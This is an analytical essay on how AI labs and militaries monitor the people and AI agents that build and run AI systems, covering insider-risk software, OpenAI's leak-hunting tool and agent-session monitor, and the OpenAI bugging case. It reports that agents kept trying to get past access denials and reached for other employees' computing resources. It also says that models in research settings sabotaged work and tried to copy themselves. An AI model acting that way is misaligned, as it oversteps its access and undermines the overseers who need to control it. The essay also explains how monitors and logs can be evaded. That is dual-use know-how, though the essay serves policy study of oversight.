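# Monitoring the people who run AI systems in laboratories and militaries

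## Who is watched, by what means, and how to judge the results

AI companies and armed forces use software to watch the people who build and run their AI systems, with the aim of stopping theft, sabotage and misuse. The software records what those people do on their computers and what they ask AI systems to do. It ranks the records so that security staff can start with whatever looks most suspicious, and in some products an AI model does part of the ranking. But the records can also make innocent people look suspicious, and staff who know about them may hesitate to raise a concern.

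An operator is a person who builds, runs, uses or supervises an AI system inside a laboratory (here, a company that develops advanced AI models) or a military. Some are researchers with access to a model's weights, the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. Others are engineers who direct AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands or editing files. Military operators include analysts who work from an AI system's output, and the crews of weapons that can select targets on their own. The monitor is the person, office or AI system that watches the operators.

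An insider is anyone with authorized access who could do harm with it, on purpose or by mistake. That includes nearly every operator, so the word is not an accusation. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach people worried about rogue AI, uses the word only for someone who betrays trust. The wider sense suits monitoring better because a monitor has to watch everyone with access before anyone knows who will abuse it.

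Employers have reason to worry about both theft and misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing leading closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes their weights worth stealing. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that insiders don't have to break in, because they already have passwords and know the systems. It also cites US charges against a Google employee over AI trade secrets allegedly taken to start a company in China. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) raises the possibility that people inside an AI company could use its unreleased models to develop bioweapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

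### Three routes to the same person

Automated watching reaches operators by three routes, and only one of them began as a way of watching people.

An insider-threat program is an organization's arrangements for preventing, detecting and investigating harm by insiders. A 2011 presidential order required such programs in the US government, and a 2012 policy told agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks, according to *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The usual tool is user activity monitoring, which records what an identified person does on a computer or network. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021) call for programs that collect and analyze information to pick out "anomalous behavior", with rules on handling the records and legal reviews. The duty extends to private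 contractors with security clearances. *Insider Threat*, from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that inspects these contractors, lists user activity monitoring among five headings for judging their programs. People with clearances may also undergo continuous vetting, in which automated record checks throughout their service replace a review every few years.

An AI company with no classified work falls outside those orders and designs its own program. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says the background checks that most technology companies buy are insufficient and proposes something closer to security clearances. Martin and Mercer note, however, that most known insiders turned harmful after they joined, which is the best argument for monitoring people who have already passed the checks.

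Agent monitoring is the automated review of what AI agents do and the instructions people gave them. Its intended target is the agent. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI added monitoring of entire agent sessions after a long-running model failed in new ways during internal use. But an agent works on somebody's instructions and usually under somebody's account, so a record of the agent's activity is also a record of that person's. Vendors have begun to combine the monitoring of agents and employees. In November 2025, Microsoft announced indicators for risky agents in the product its customers use to look for risky employees.

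The remaining route is a rule that requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an AI system's action or can stop it. The best-known military case is US weapons policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive's wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

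A rule of this kind creates a need for proof that the human did the job. The EU's AI Act requires such proof for one group of civilian systems, those that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions. This is a two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to take part in a sensitive act. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system's logs to identify those people. These obligations apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Act exempts purely military systems, so it doesn't bind weapon crews, but it shows how a safeguard against a machine can produce records about named people. Those records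 can count against them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that if the system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed instructions will matter.

### From a copied file to a sanction

Suppose an engineer makes an innocent request, asking a coding agent to copy a folder of test results to a cloud drive so that a colleague in another office can open it. Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows how such an act enters a log, and Microsoft's manuals for Purview Insider Risk Management show what can happen next. These products serve only as an example, and a laboratory may well use its own tools.

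When the agent runs the copy command, Claude Code produces a log entry. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that the entry carries the identity of the developer who started the session, because the agent has no separate account. The employer receives nothing until an administrator sets up the export. By default, the entry gives the length of the developer's request but omits its wording and details such as file paths, unless an administrator chooses to include them.

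Logs of an agent's actions can mislead reviewers about who was responsible. If an engineer asks for one folder and the agent copies three, the log records all three under the engineer's name, and a reviewer cannot tell who decided to copy the other two without seeing the wording of the request. Recording the wording would settle this, but it would also store everything else the engineer typed. Some organizations also connect the agent through a bare access key instead of a personal account. The log entry then identifies only an installation and a session, so the employer has to work out who was using the agent and may name the wrong person. A guilty engineer may also be able to avoid detection, because developers can turn off a log export unless administrators lock the setting.

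Claude Code leaves the scoring to other software. In Microsoft's product, the score depends on the type, amount and frequency of the activity and on the user's history of risky activity, according to Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities*. Reviewers also see whether the activity was unusual for that user. An engineer who has just changed projects will look unusual for weeks. A thief who copies a little every day may look normal, although the software counters this by adding up small transfers over time. Microsoft also lets employers bring someone into a policy's scope after a poor performance review or a demotion, so the same copying might draw no score before the event and a high one afterwards. Employers can also name priority users for more aggressive scoring, and a manager with influence over that list could use it to target a critic without altering any logs.

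The software raises an alert when activity meets the policy's conditions. A lower threshold catches more real thefts but also produces more false positives, meaning innocent people or acts that get flagged. Microsoft's own example of a trigger is a user who simply copied a file to a USB device. The software combines each user's alerts into one, and its severity can rise as more activity accumulates before anyone reviews it, so a slow review team can make an innocent engineer look worse. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* describes an AI agent the company offers to shorten the queue by sorting alerts first, which adds another point where a real case can be missed.

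A human reviewer then dismisses the alert or opens a case. Reviewers can dismiss up to 400 alerts at once, which saves time but makes it easy to dismiss an important one by mistake. By default they see a pseudonym such as ANON2340 instead of the engineer's name, which Microsoft intends as a guard against bias and conflicts of interest. Once they open a case, however, they can read the files and emails connected with the alert.

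Investigators can also skip the earlier steps and pull up to 90 days of a chosen person's activity without any alert, for instance after a tip. This is useful because colleagues often notice things that software misses, but it is also the point at which a grudge can most easily influence an investigation. Microsoft's protections are restricted roles and an audit log of what the reviewers do, but the log protects the engineer only if someone independent of the reviewers reads it.

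The last step is deciding on sanctions. For an accidental breach, the product offers a reminder notice or a pointer to training, and for a more serious one, the reviewer can refer the case to legal investigators. People decide whether to warn, dismiss or prosecute, and they may punish a mistake as if it were theft, or use a real breach as a pretext for punishing someone for another reason. Outsiders can rarely tell which has happened. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company cited rules on sensitive information and denied that the decision was about speaking out, while the researchers feared the dismissals would discourage open disagreement. The article does not connect the case with monitoring software, but other staff draw their own lessons from a dismissal however the investigation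 began.

### Four tests

An employer could call a monitoring system a success on very different grounds, so it helps to fix the grounds in advance.

The first test of a monitor is detection, which covers both the share of harmful insiders it flags and the number of innocent people it flags. The results depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the people watched who are harmful insiders. If the base rate is tiny, even an accurate monitor can flag far more innocent people than harmful insiders.

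Deterrence prevents harm by making insiders who might cause it expect to be caught. Martin and Mercer say it influences intentions by making these people feel "vulnerable to detection".

The privacy test covers what the monitor collects about people beyond what its purpose requires, and who can see it. It also covers chilling effects, which occur when people give up lawful or useful conduct because they fear being watched or punished. For example, an engineer might stop asking an agent to look for flaws in the company's safety tests because the question could look bad in a log.

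A monitor should also resist capture, which happens when it comes to serve the people it should watch, or one faction or leader, instead of its stated purpose. A security office may have been captured if it never opens a case on a senior executive, or if it opens cases mostly on the chief executive's opponents.

The number of insiders caught cannot show both how well monitoring catches people and how well it deters them, though employers tend to cite it as evidence of both. Suppose a company has ten thefts a year and discovers two. It installs a monitor, staff hear about it, and thefts fall to five, of which the company discovers four. Recorded thefts have doubled although actual thefts have halved. A year with no catches is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that nobody tried, that the monitor deterred everyone, or that it missed every theft. Monitoring can also have one effect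 without the other. A secret monitor may catch thieves without deterring any, and a visible camera that records nothing may still deter them.

Detection and deterrence need different kinds of evidence. To measure detection, an employer can plant test cases, such as a trusted employee who copies marked files on instruction, and count how many the monitor flags. The employer also has to count the innocent staff flagged over the same period. Measuring deterrence requires comparing similar groups with and without monitoring, or the same group before and after monitoring begins, using a measure of harm that does not rely on the monitor. A shop can count its stock, but there is no measure that simple for model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place.

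### Why most of the evidence comes from elsewhere

There is little direct evidence from AI laboratories on any of the four tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. That might mean that existing defenses work, that few people have tried, or that thieves avoided detection. Martin and Mercer warn that organizations underestimate insider activity because capable insiders hide it, and they call the evidence base on insider risk "flimsy" for both humans and AI systems. Manuals like Anthropic's and Microsoft's show how a product works but not how often it is right.

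Better evidence exists on monitored workplaces, two-person rules and security clearances, but each case needs its own argument for why the evidence applies to a laboratory. Much depends on whether people in the original setting knew about the monitoring, whether the harmful act left a trace that the monitor could record, how common harmful insiders were, and what happened to those who were caught. Many cashiers steal small sums, and the employer can count the till the next morning, whereas a researcher who copies a model's weights may do it once, for a foreign government, with a new job already waiting abroad. A study showing that monitoring reduces theft by cashiers is some reason to expect an effect on careless or opportunistic laboratory staff, but a much weaker reason to expect an effect on the researcher, whose single act could harm the laboratory more than all the others' acts combined.

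## How AI companies monitor their own staff

AI companies say little publicly about how they monitor employees, but their job adverts have to describe the work. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes adverts from OpenAI and Anthropic for people to investigate colleagues. Companies tend to call this work "insider risk", and it is their version of an insider-threat program.

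### What investigators can see

OpenAI tells applicants that evidence may turn up in logs, forensic examinations of devices, access records, public sources or interviews. Both companies want investigators who know the same kinds of software: log-management systems, which gather security records from across the company into one place; data-loss tools, which raise an alert when sensitive files seem to be leaving the company; and behavior analytics, which is used to find people whose behavior suddenly changes.

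The software scores unusual behavior by comparing each person's activity with what is normal for them. A simple version averages some measure over the past few weeks, then calculates how many standard deviations today's figure is from that average. A standard deviation is roughly the size of an ordinary day-to-day swing. Suppose an engineer downloads 2 gigabytes on a typical day, with a standard deviation of 1 gigabyte. A 12-gigabyte day is ten standard deviations above the average and would go near the top of the queue, whether the engineer was stealing files or moving to a new laptop.

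This method assumes that the person was honest while the software was learning. The technology site TechRadar points out that someone who joins as a spy has no innocent period to use as a baseline. If the engineer had downloaded 12 gigabytes every day since the first week, the software would treat that as normal. Comparing people with colleagues in the same job avoids this problem, but it also flags anyone whose job is unusual, and many people in a research laboratory do work that nobody else does.

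A case can begin with an alert or with an investigator's own suspicion. In its advert, OpenAI asks for someone who will hunt for threats before they cause harm, working with human resources, lawyers, the IT department and sometimes the police. Anthropic's internal-risk investigators handle technical alerts, run whole inquiries and hold "sensitive interviews" with staff, 虎嗅网 reports. They also look into whether outsiders are targeting an employee, so some of the people they investigate are potential victims. Anthropic's advert says they should use Claude, the company's own model, to work faster. When the same investigator judges the alert and runs the inquiry, human resources and the lawyers may be the only people able to object that the evidence was weak from the start.

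Companies also control where people can go. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and puts its private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but didn't describe what the vetting covers. 虎嗅网 reports that the security chief of Verkada, a security-camera company, advises companies handling national-security work to examine applicants' finances and social media, use lie detectors where necessary and keep checking finances after hiring. This is one executive's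 recommendation and doesn't show what the laboratories do.

### OpenAI's leak-hunting tool

Scoring behavior means watching everyone in case somebody does something wrong. An investigator who already knows that information has got out can work backward from it, and OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to do this. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported the practice in February 2026 on the word of one person familiar with it. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* gives the steps:

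1. A news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, and the security team feeds its text into the tool.
2. The tool searches internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails for the same information.
3. It suggests files or channels that the information could have come from, and shows who had access to them.

No one has publicly confirmed that the method has caught a leaker, and The Decoder says it is unclear whether it ever has. OpenAI's engineers have presented an internal agent that answers employees' questions by searching Slack messages and Google Docs. The Decoder suspects that the leak-hunting tool may share this agent's design. If so, a company that has built a good search assistant for its staff already has most of what it needs to search for leakers.

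The tool lists people who could have leaked, which is much weaker evidence than it may look. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and a tenth of them could open the document behind a story. The tool produces 400 names, and if one person leaked, at least 399 of them are innocent. If access were spread at random, a second story based on a different document would cut the list to 40, and a third would cut it to four. But people who can open one of a team's files can usually open the rest, so a real list would shrink much more slowly. The leaker might not be on the list at all if they heard the news from a colleague.

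Investigators therefore need more than a list to identify a person. In the leak inquiry that led OpenAI to dismiss three safety researchers in October 2026, investigators examined the researchers' phones, according to 虎嗅网. All three denied leaking.

### The recording device in the conference room

A criminal case at OpenAI gives a more detailed picture of how a laboratory investigates an employee. On October 9, 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room and have charged him with one count under the federal Wiretap Act. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), from a Hong Kong broadcaster's news site. The account that follows comes mostly from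 the complaint and from OpenAI, and no court has tested it yet.

An OpenAI team that looks for hidden surveillance equipment found the recorder on September 30 while physically searching the room, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that someone had plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television and covered it with toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. User activity monitoring could easily have missed it, because a recorder that stores sound on its own memory card does not need to connect to the company's network.

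Cameras supplied much of the evidence against Alfozan. The conference room had no camera when the listening device was installed, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded him near the room, which he had no authority to use. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports about six such occasions in September. Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) reports ten days, and places Alfozan near the room from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. on September 28, the day of the alleged installation. After the device was discovered, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on October 5 it filmed him looking behind the television. That day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet, his identification and a second recording board.

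If the allegations are true, the cameras did not deter him, though they helped to identify him afterward. Forlini calls his return to the room on October 5 a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI says it restricted his access, suspended his network account and put him on leave between the discovery and the arrest, but it may have done so after October 5, since it was coordinating with the FBI on when to dismiss him.

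OpenAI said it used its AI models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and so identified the employee who had planted it, ABC News reports. The company hasn't explained what the models examined. They may have analyzed the recorder's software, searched access records or matched questions in the logs of an internal agent, and each of those would be a different kind of monitoring. It's also impossible to tell how much the models contributed beyond the camera footage. OpenAI sells AI models, so it has a commercial reason to stress their part in the case.

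Alfozan's questions to AI systems are the part of the case most relevant to agent monitoring. About six weeks before the alleged installation, he asked one of OpenAI's internal agents which meeting rooms held six or more people and where meetings with outside partners usually took place, according to the affidavit that Gioino describes. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for employees to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, gives this detail and also says that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

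Between September 24 and 30, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask for help building "a continuous audio recorder", encrypting its memory card and adding a second unit. Prosecutors attribute these prompts to Alfozan and have not charged his wife.

In August, OpenAI could have reviewed the questions put to its own internal agent. But employees ask about meeting rooms all the time, and if every such question had raised an alert, the one that mattered would have been hard to find. The questions look more suspicious alongside the searches about Saudi ministers, although an engineer thinking about a job in Saudi Arabia might have asked some of them too. The chatbot prompts were far more explicit, but they came from a personal account that an employer would not normally see. OpenAI had not told Gioino whether his questions raised any alert before the sweep. The case shows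 that AI logs can help investigators reconstruct a plan once they have a suspect, but it remains unclear whether the logs could have provided a warning.

The suspected motive remains in dispute. A magistrate judge granted bail of $1 million on November 24, citing insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They have since asked that he be returned to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, and a hearing was set for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to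 Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

The harm is also uncertain. When OpenAI copied the memory card, investigators could not recover or decrypt any of its files, so nobody has established that the device captured a conversation. OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

### More investigators

The companies were already hiring security staff before the arrest. Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks the workforce, counted 9 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. At OpenAI the count rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports these figures, which Reuters compiled, and typical salaries of $200,000 to $500,000.

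Both companies' hiring more than doubled in a year, but the figures don't show how many people monitor staff. Counterintelligence also includes work on outside threats. Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineers, for example, track foreign hacking groups. A fast-growing company will also hire more people of most kinds, so the number of investigators per thousand employees would be a better measure.

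The adverts suggest that the work has changed as well as grown. In early 2024 OpenAI sought an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. Its recent advert for a senior investigator requires at least eight years and a US security clearance, with base pay of $230,400 to $500,000, 虎嗅网 reports. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes a former director of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, according to Constantin. Unlike most software engineers, these people know how foreign intelligence services recruit employees.

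### The case for monitoring

The main argument for monitoring staff is the risk of espionage. When the US government arrested Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, the Department of Justice accused him of stealing more than 500 confidential files of AI trade secrets while secretly working for companies based in China. Data-transfer alerts are meant to detect this kind of copying, and model weights would be an even more attractive target than those files.

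Fake job applicants are a newer worry. Anthropic said in a 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that people "seeking employment under false identities" have targeted the company and that it expects more of them, Constantin reports. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could put pressure on employees. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in such a filing, but the statement about false identities describes something that has already happened. It doesn't say how many people applied this way or whether any were hired.

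AI has made this kind of fraud easier. According to TechRadar, a small group can use generative AI to write applications, forge documents and answer questions live during remote interviews. The obvious response is better identity checks, which intrude on people only once, before they are hired. Monitoring is a backup for catching applicants who get through, but behavior analytics works least well on people who were dishonest from their first day.

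Some of the pressure for tighter security has come from employees. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping up with competitors, AsiaOne reports. One complaint was that anyone with access to a shared code repository could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have given some protection, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

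OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its shared repository does not contain model weights. It also says its recent actions show that its security program is working. In August 2026, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one Reuters source.

In early 2023, a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal staff forum. Employee Leopold Aschenbrenner then wrote to the board that the company was doing far too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking information, and he considers the dismissal political, according to 虎嗅网.

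These complaints are a better argument for limiting access than for watching people. Closing a repository to employees who don't need it prevents theft without anyone reading their messages, and it leaves fewer people to investigate after a leak. If 20 people could open a file instead of 400, the leak-hunting tool would produce 20 names. Researchers drew a similar lesson from the Alfozan case and called for tighter controls on what employees can access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). Some proposals would go further and require several people to approve any access to model weights.

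Restricting access slows research, because researchers borrow from one another's projects and must request access to each locked folder and wait for it. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. Monitoring may appeal to companies partly because it lets people keep their broad access and slows down only those whom the software flags.

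Government interest adds to the pressure on AI companies to monitor their staff closely. The White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry in September 2026. When the Department of Justice announced Alfozan's arrest two weeks later, the director of national intelligence said the case proved the importance of the president's new Super Intelligence Force. When officials describe a company's secrets as a national security matter, it is harder for that company to defend light monitoring of its own staff.

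Monitoring employees does not stop outsiders from getting in by other routes. Cathedral, a security company taking part in Anthropic's program for finding vulnerabilities, targeted the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customer records and IT. In less than 12 hours, its AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to 虎嗅网. Anthropic said the test affected a limited set of systems and did not reach model weights or code. The test did not depend on any employee doing something wrong, so even a perfect record of employee behavior would not have pointed to a culprit.

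Monitoring of senior executives is another gap. The chief executive of a chipmaker lost his position in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. China denies any espionage, and the company's board does not think the relationship compromised company secrets, according to Ma. A former security chief at ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, estimates that 90% of companies ignore the risk of someone infiltrating their leadership. That figure is one person's impression, but security staff do have difficulty monitoring a chief executive, who can overrule them.

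## What monitoring AI agents reveals about their users

Safety teams at an AI company, like its insider-risk investigators, can read what employees have been doing. They check the work of the company's AI agents using session records, which include employees' instructions and the contents of files the employees were working on. The records can also expose an embarrassing mistake in an employee's code or show that the employee rarely starts work before noon.

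A record of the employee's instructions can also protect them from false suspicion. While testing a new monitor on replays of internal sessions, OpenAI found that a long-running model had tried, without good reason, to connect to computing resources belonging to other employees. A reviewer who saw those commands without the instructions might wrongly suspect the employee who started the session of snooping on colleagues. OpenAI rated the incident as low-severity, but a company might treat it more seriously if an employee had typed the same commands.

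### OpenAI's monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), its GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews the whole conversation within 30 minutes of the end of a session, including the employee's messages, the agent's reasoning, and the commands the agent ran with their results. The monitor checks for behavior that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. It assigns each session a category and severity level, and people on the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team receive the suspicious cases.

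A monitor that checks both whether an agent did what its user wanted and whether its actions were allowed can reveal misconduct by people, even though its purpose is to catch misbehaving agents. If an agent ignores what its user wanted, the user has done nothing wrong. But if an engineer asks an agent to copy restricted files and it obeys, the engineer is the one who broke the rules.

Sometimes an agent misbehaves partly because of its developer prompt, a set of standing instructions, and the person using it is not to blame. Tarre describes an agent that met an "Access is denied" error and kept trying to get past the restriction. OpenAI concluded that the developer prompt had encouraged this. Rewriting the prompt made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them. The employee running such a session may never have seen the prompt.

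Over five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as an agent scheming against the company. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many because OpenAI's testers were deliberately provoking bad behavior. The monitor also flagged every session that employees had reported separately, but this is a fairly weak test because employees report only what they notice. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary use.

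OpenAI's main privacy argument is that humans see only the sessions that look problematic. Alerts are rare, so most employees don't have a colleague reading their work. But automated review still covers all but about 0.1% of the company's internal coding traffic, so an engineer has almost nowhere to ask an agent an awkward question without being monitored.

The system has changed since then. A monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 can pause a long-running session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm. Employees may prefer this because they can correct the monitor immediately. But alerting the user would not stop an insider who had told the agent to misbehave, so a company worried about theft would want security staff to see the alert as well. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several automated stages that, by October,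 came before any human response. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that outside testers from the research group METR found gaps in the company's monitoring in 2026.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic does this. Its February 2026 risk report lists automatic monitoring of the company's internal use of Claude Code among its safeguards.

### What the alert rate means for one employee

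If "tens of millions" means 20 million, OpenAI's monitor raised one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions. An engineer who runs 2,000 sessions a year, or about eight each working day, could expect one alert every ten years. If the total was 80 million, the engineer could expect one every 40 years. The rate for ordinary work is even lower, because so many of the alerts came from tests.

But eight sessions a day may be far too low an estimate. If 4,000 employees produced those 20 million sessions in five months, each would have averaged 1,000 a month, or nearly 50 each working day, which is possible if people run several agents at once or set them to start automatically. With 1,000 alerts in those five months, the average employee could expect one every 20 months, regardless of the total number of sessions. If half the alerts came from tests, the interval would be a little over three years.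 An ordinary employee could therefore have several alerts in a career, even though very few sessions produce one.

Some users would also trigger more alerts than others because of their jobs. Someone who repairs access controls gives agents tasks that involve restrictions all day, and would probably set off the monitor more often than someone who designs web pages.

OpenAI's March figures don't include a false-positive rate, which is the share of sessions with nothing wrong that the monitor flagged anyway. The published total of 1,000 combines these false alarms with planted tests and cases in which agents really did overstep. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies report how often an AI monitor raises false alarms and what fraction of known bad behavior it catches. The March figures don't include that fraction for everyday work either.

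The alerts can also produce more false alarms when they are used to judge people rather than agents. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 alerts were tests, and that in 300 of the other 400 an agent had misbehaved. As a monitor of agents, the system raised 100 false alarms in 20 million sessions, or one in 200,000. Suppose also that none of the 400 employees had done anything wrong. As a monitor of people, the same system raised 400 false alarms, or one in 50,000. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two rates would exist wherever agents misbehave without being told to. A better monitor could widen the gap by catching more misbehaving agents whose users were innocent.

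### Treating AI models as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government and its contractors should extend their insider-threat programs for people to cover AI models, because models can do harm through authorized access just as human insiders can. Models now have access to classified networks, and in research settings they have sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Most US policies define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so a model with the same access as a cleared analyst may fall outside the program.

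The memo proposes to close this gap by adapting the measures the government uses on people. Agencies would test each model in conditions resembling its intended job, hoping to provoke bad behavior before it can do harm. They would then monitor the model continuously, blocking and reporting harmful actions. They would also decide in advance which kinds of behavior should lead them to revoke a model's access, much as officials judge security clearance applicants against common guidelines. Controls would limit the damage from any harmful model that the tests and monitoring missed.

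The comparison with staff works best for carelessness. In March, OpenAI similarly reported that its agents were too eager to finish a task and that it had found no sign that they had aims of their own. Such an agent resembles an employee who props open a secure door to save time. The comparison with a spy rests more heavily on staged experiments, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model may not behave the same way in real use. Anthropic nevertheless plans for this more serious possibility, and one of its risk reports considers a model that misuses powerful access within an organization.

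Deterrence transfers less well to AI models, because the threat of dismissal or prison has no obvious counterpart for them. Investigators also can't vet a model by checking its debts and foreign contacts, as they would an employee's, because it has none. But they can run the same model through thousands of staged temptations, which no employer could do to its staff. A flaw found in one session may also recur in every other session that uses the same model, whereas one employee's theft of files is little evidence about their colleagues.

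Whistleblowing shows how a rule written for models can go wrong when applied to people. Pistillo and colleagues count whistleblowing among the harmful things a model might do, and define it as reporting information without telling the model's developer or deployer. But an employee who reports wrongdoing to a regulator may be acting lawfully. If that employee asks an agent to help draft the complaint, a monitor built to catch whistleblowing models could flag the session.

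A company can read every word a model produces without intruding on the model as it would on an employee, but the same log contains employees' messages, so complete monitoring also affects their privacy. The memo notes that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users, and it recommends continuous monitoring of models inside government. It doesn't discuss what should happen to the data of the people using them.

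People who design agent monitoring may overlook what it reveals about users because they come from a different field than personnel security. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* criticizes security practitioners for mostly ignoring AI and AI experts for mostly ignoring insider risk. Martin and Mercer likewise find no meaningful exchange between AI and personnel security. This gap is a reason to take seriously the proposal to put agent logs into insider-threat programs, since an AI safety team may lack the record-handling rules and legal reviews that US insider-threat programs must have. But doing so also gives the logs to people whose job is to investigate staff.

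Regulation is already bringing the two kinds of monitoring together. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models. The guide recommends covering misbehaving models and dishonest employees in one report, and includes questions about whether companies log all interactions with their internal models and search those logs for unusual patterns of use. It would keep the part about employees confidential, since a malicious insider could learn from it. That is sensible, but honest employees then could not learn from the report how their company uses the logs.

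### Reusing safety logs against staff

Once a company has stored sessions to monitor its AI agents, it can also use them to monitor employees. A manager could count each engineer's sessions as a measure of effort, although an engineer who gives one carefully considered instruction may achieve more than one who gives fifty bad ones. An investigator looking for a leaker could search the sessions along with the Slack messages and emails that OpenAI's leak-hunting tool reportedly examines. A reviewer who opens a session to check the agent might learn that the employee has been applying for another job.

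The records needed for this kind of monitoring exist well beyond AI laboratories. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Microsoft's system copies employees' Copilot prompts and the answers into a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search. OpenAI's documents for business customers also describe logs of users' prompts and agents' responses. Illingworth wrote at the end of September 2026 that no employer had been shown to have disciplined anyone for what they typed into a company AI tool. This is only slightly reassuring, because employers seldom publish the evidence behind a dismissal.

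In the OpenAI bugging case, the prosecution's affidavit against Abdulrahman Alfozan cited questions he had allegedly put to one of the company's internal agents. Nobody has said whether those questions came from safety monitoring or from ordinary records of the tool's use, though the difference may not matter much to employees deciding what to type.

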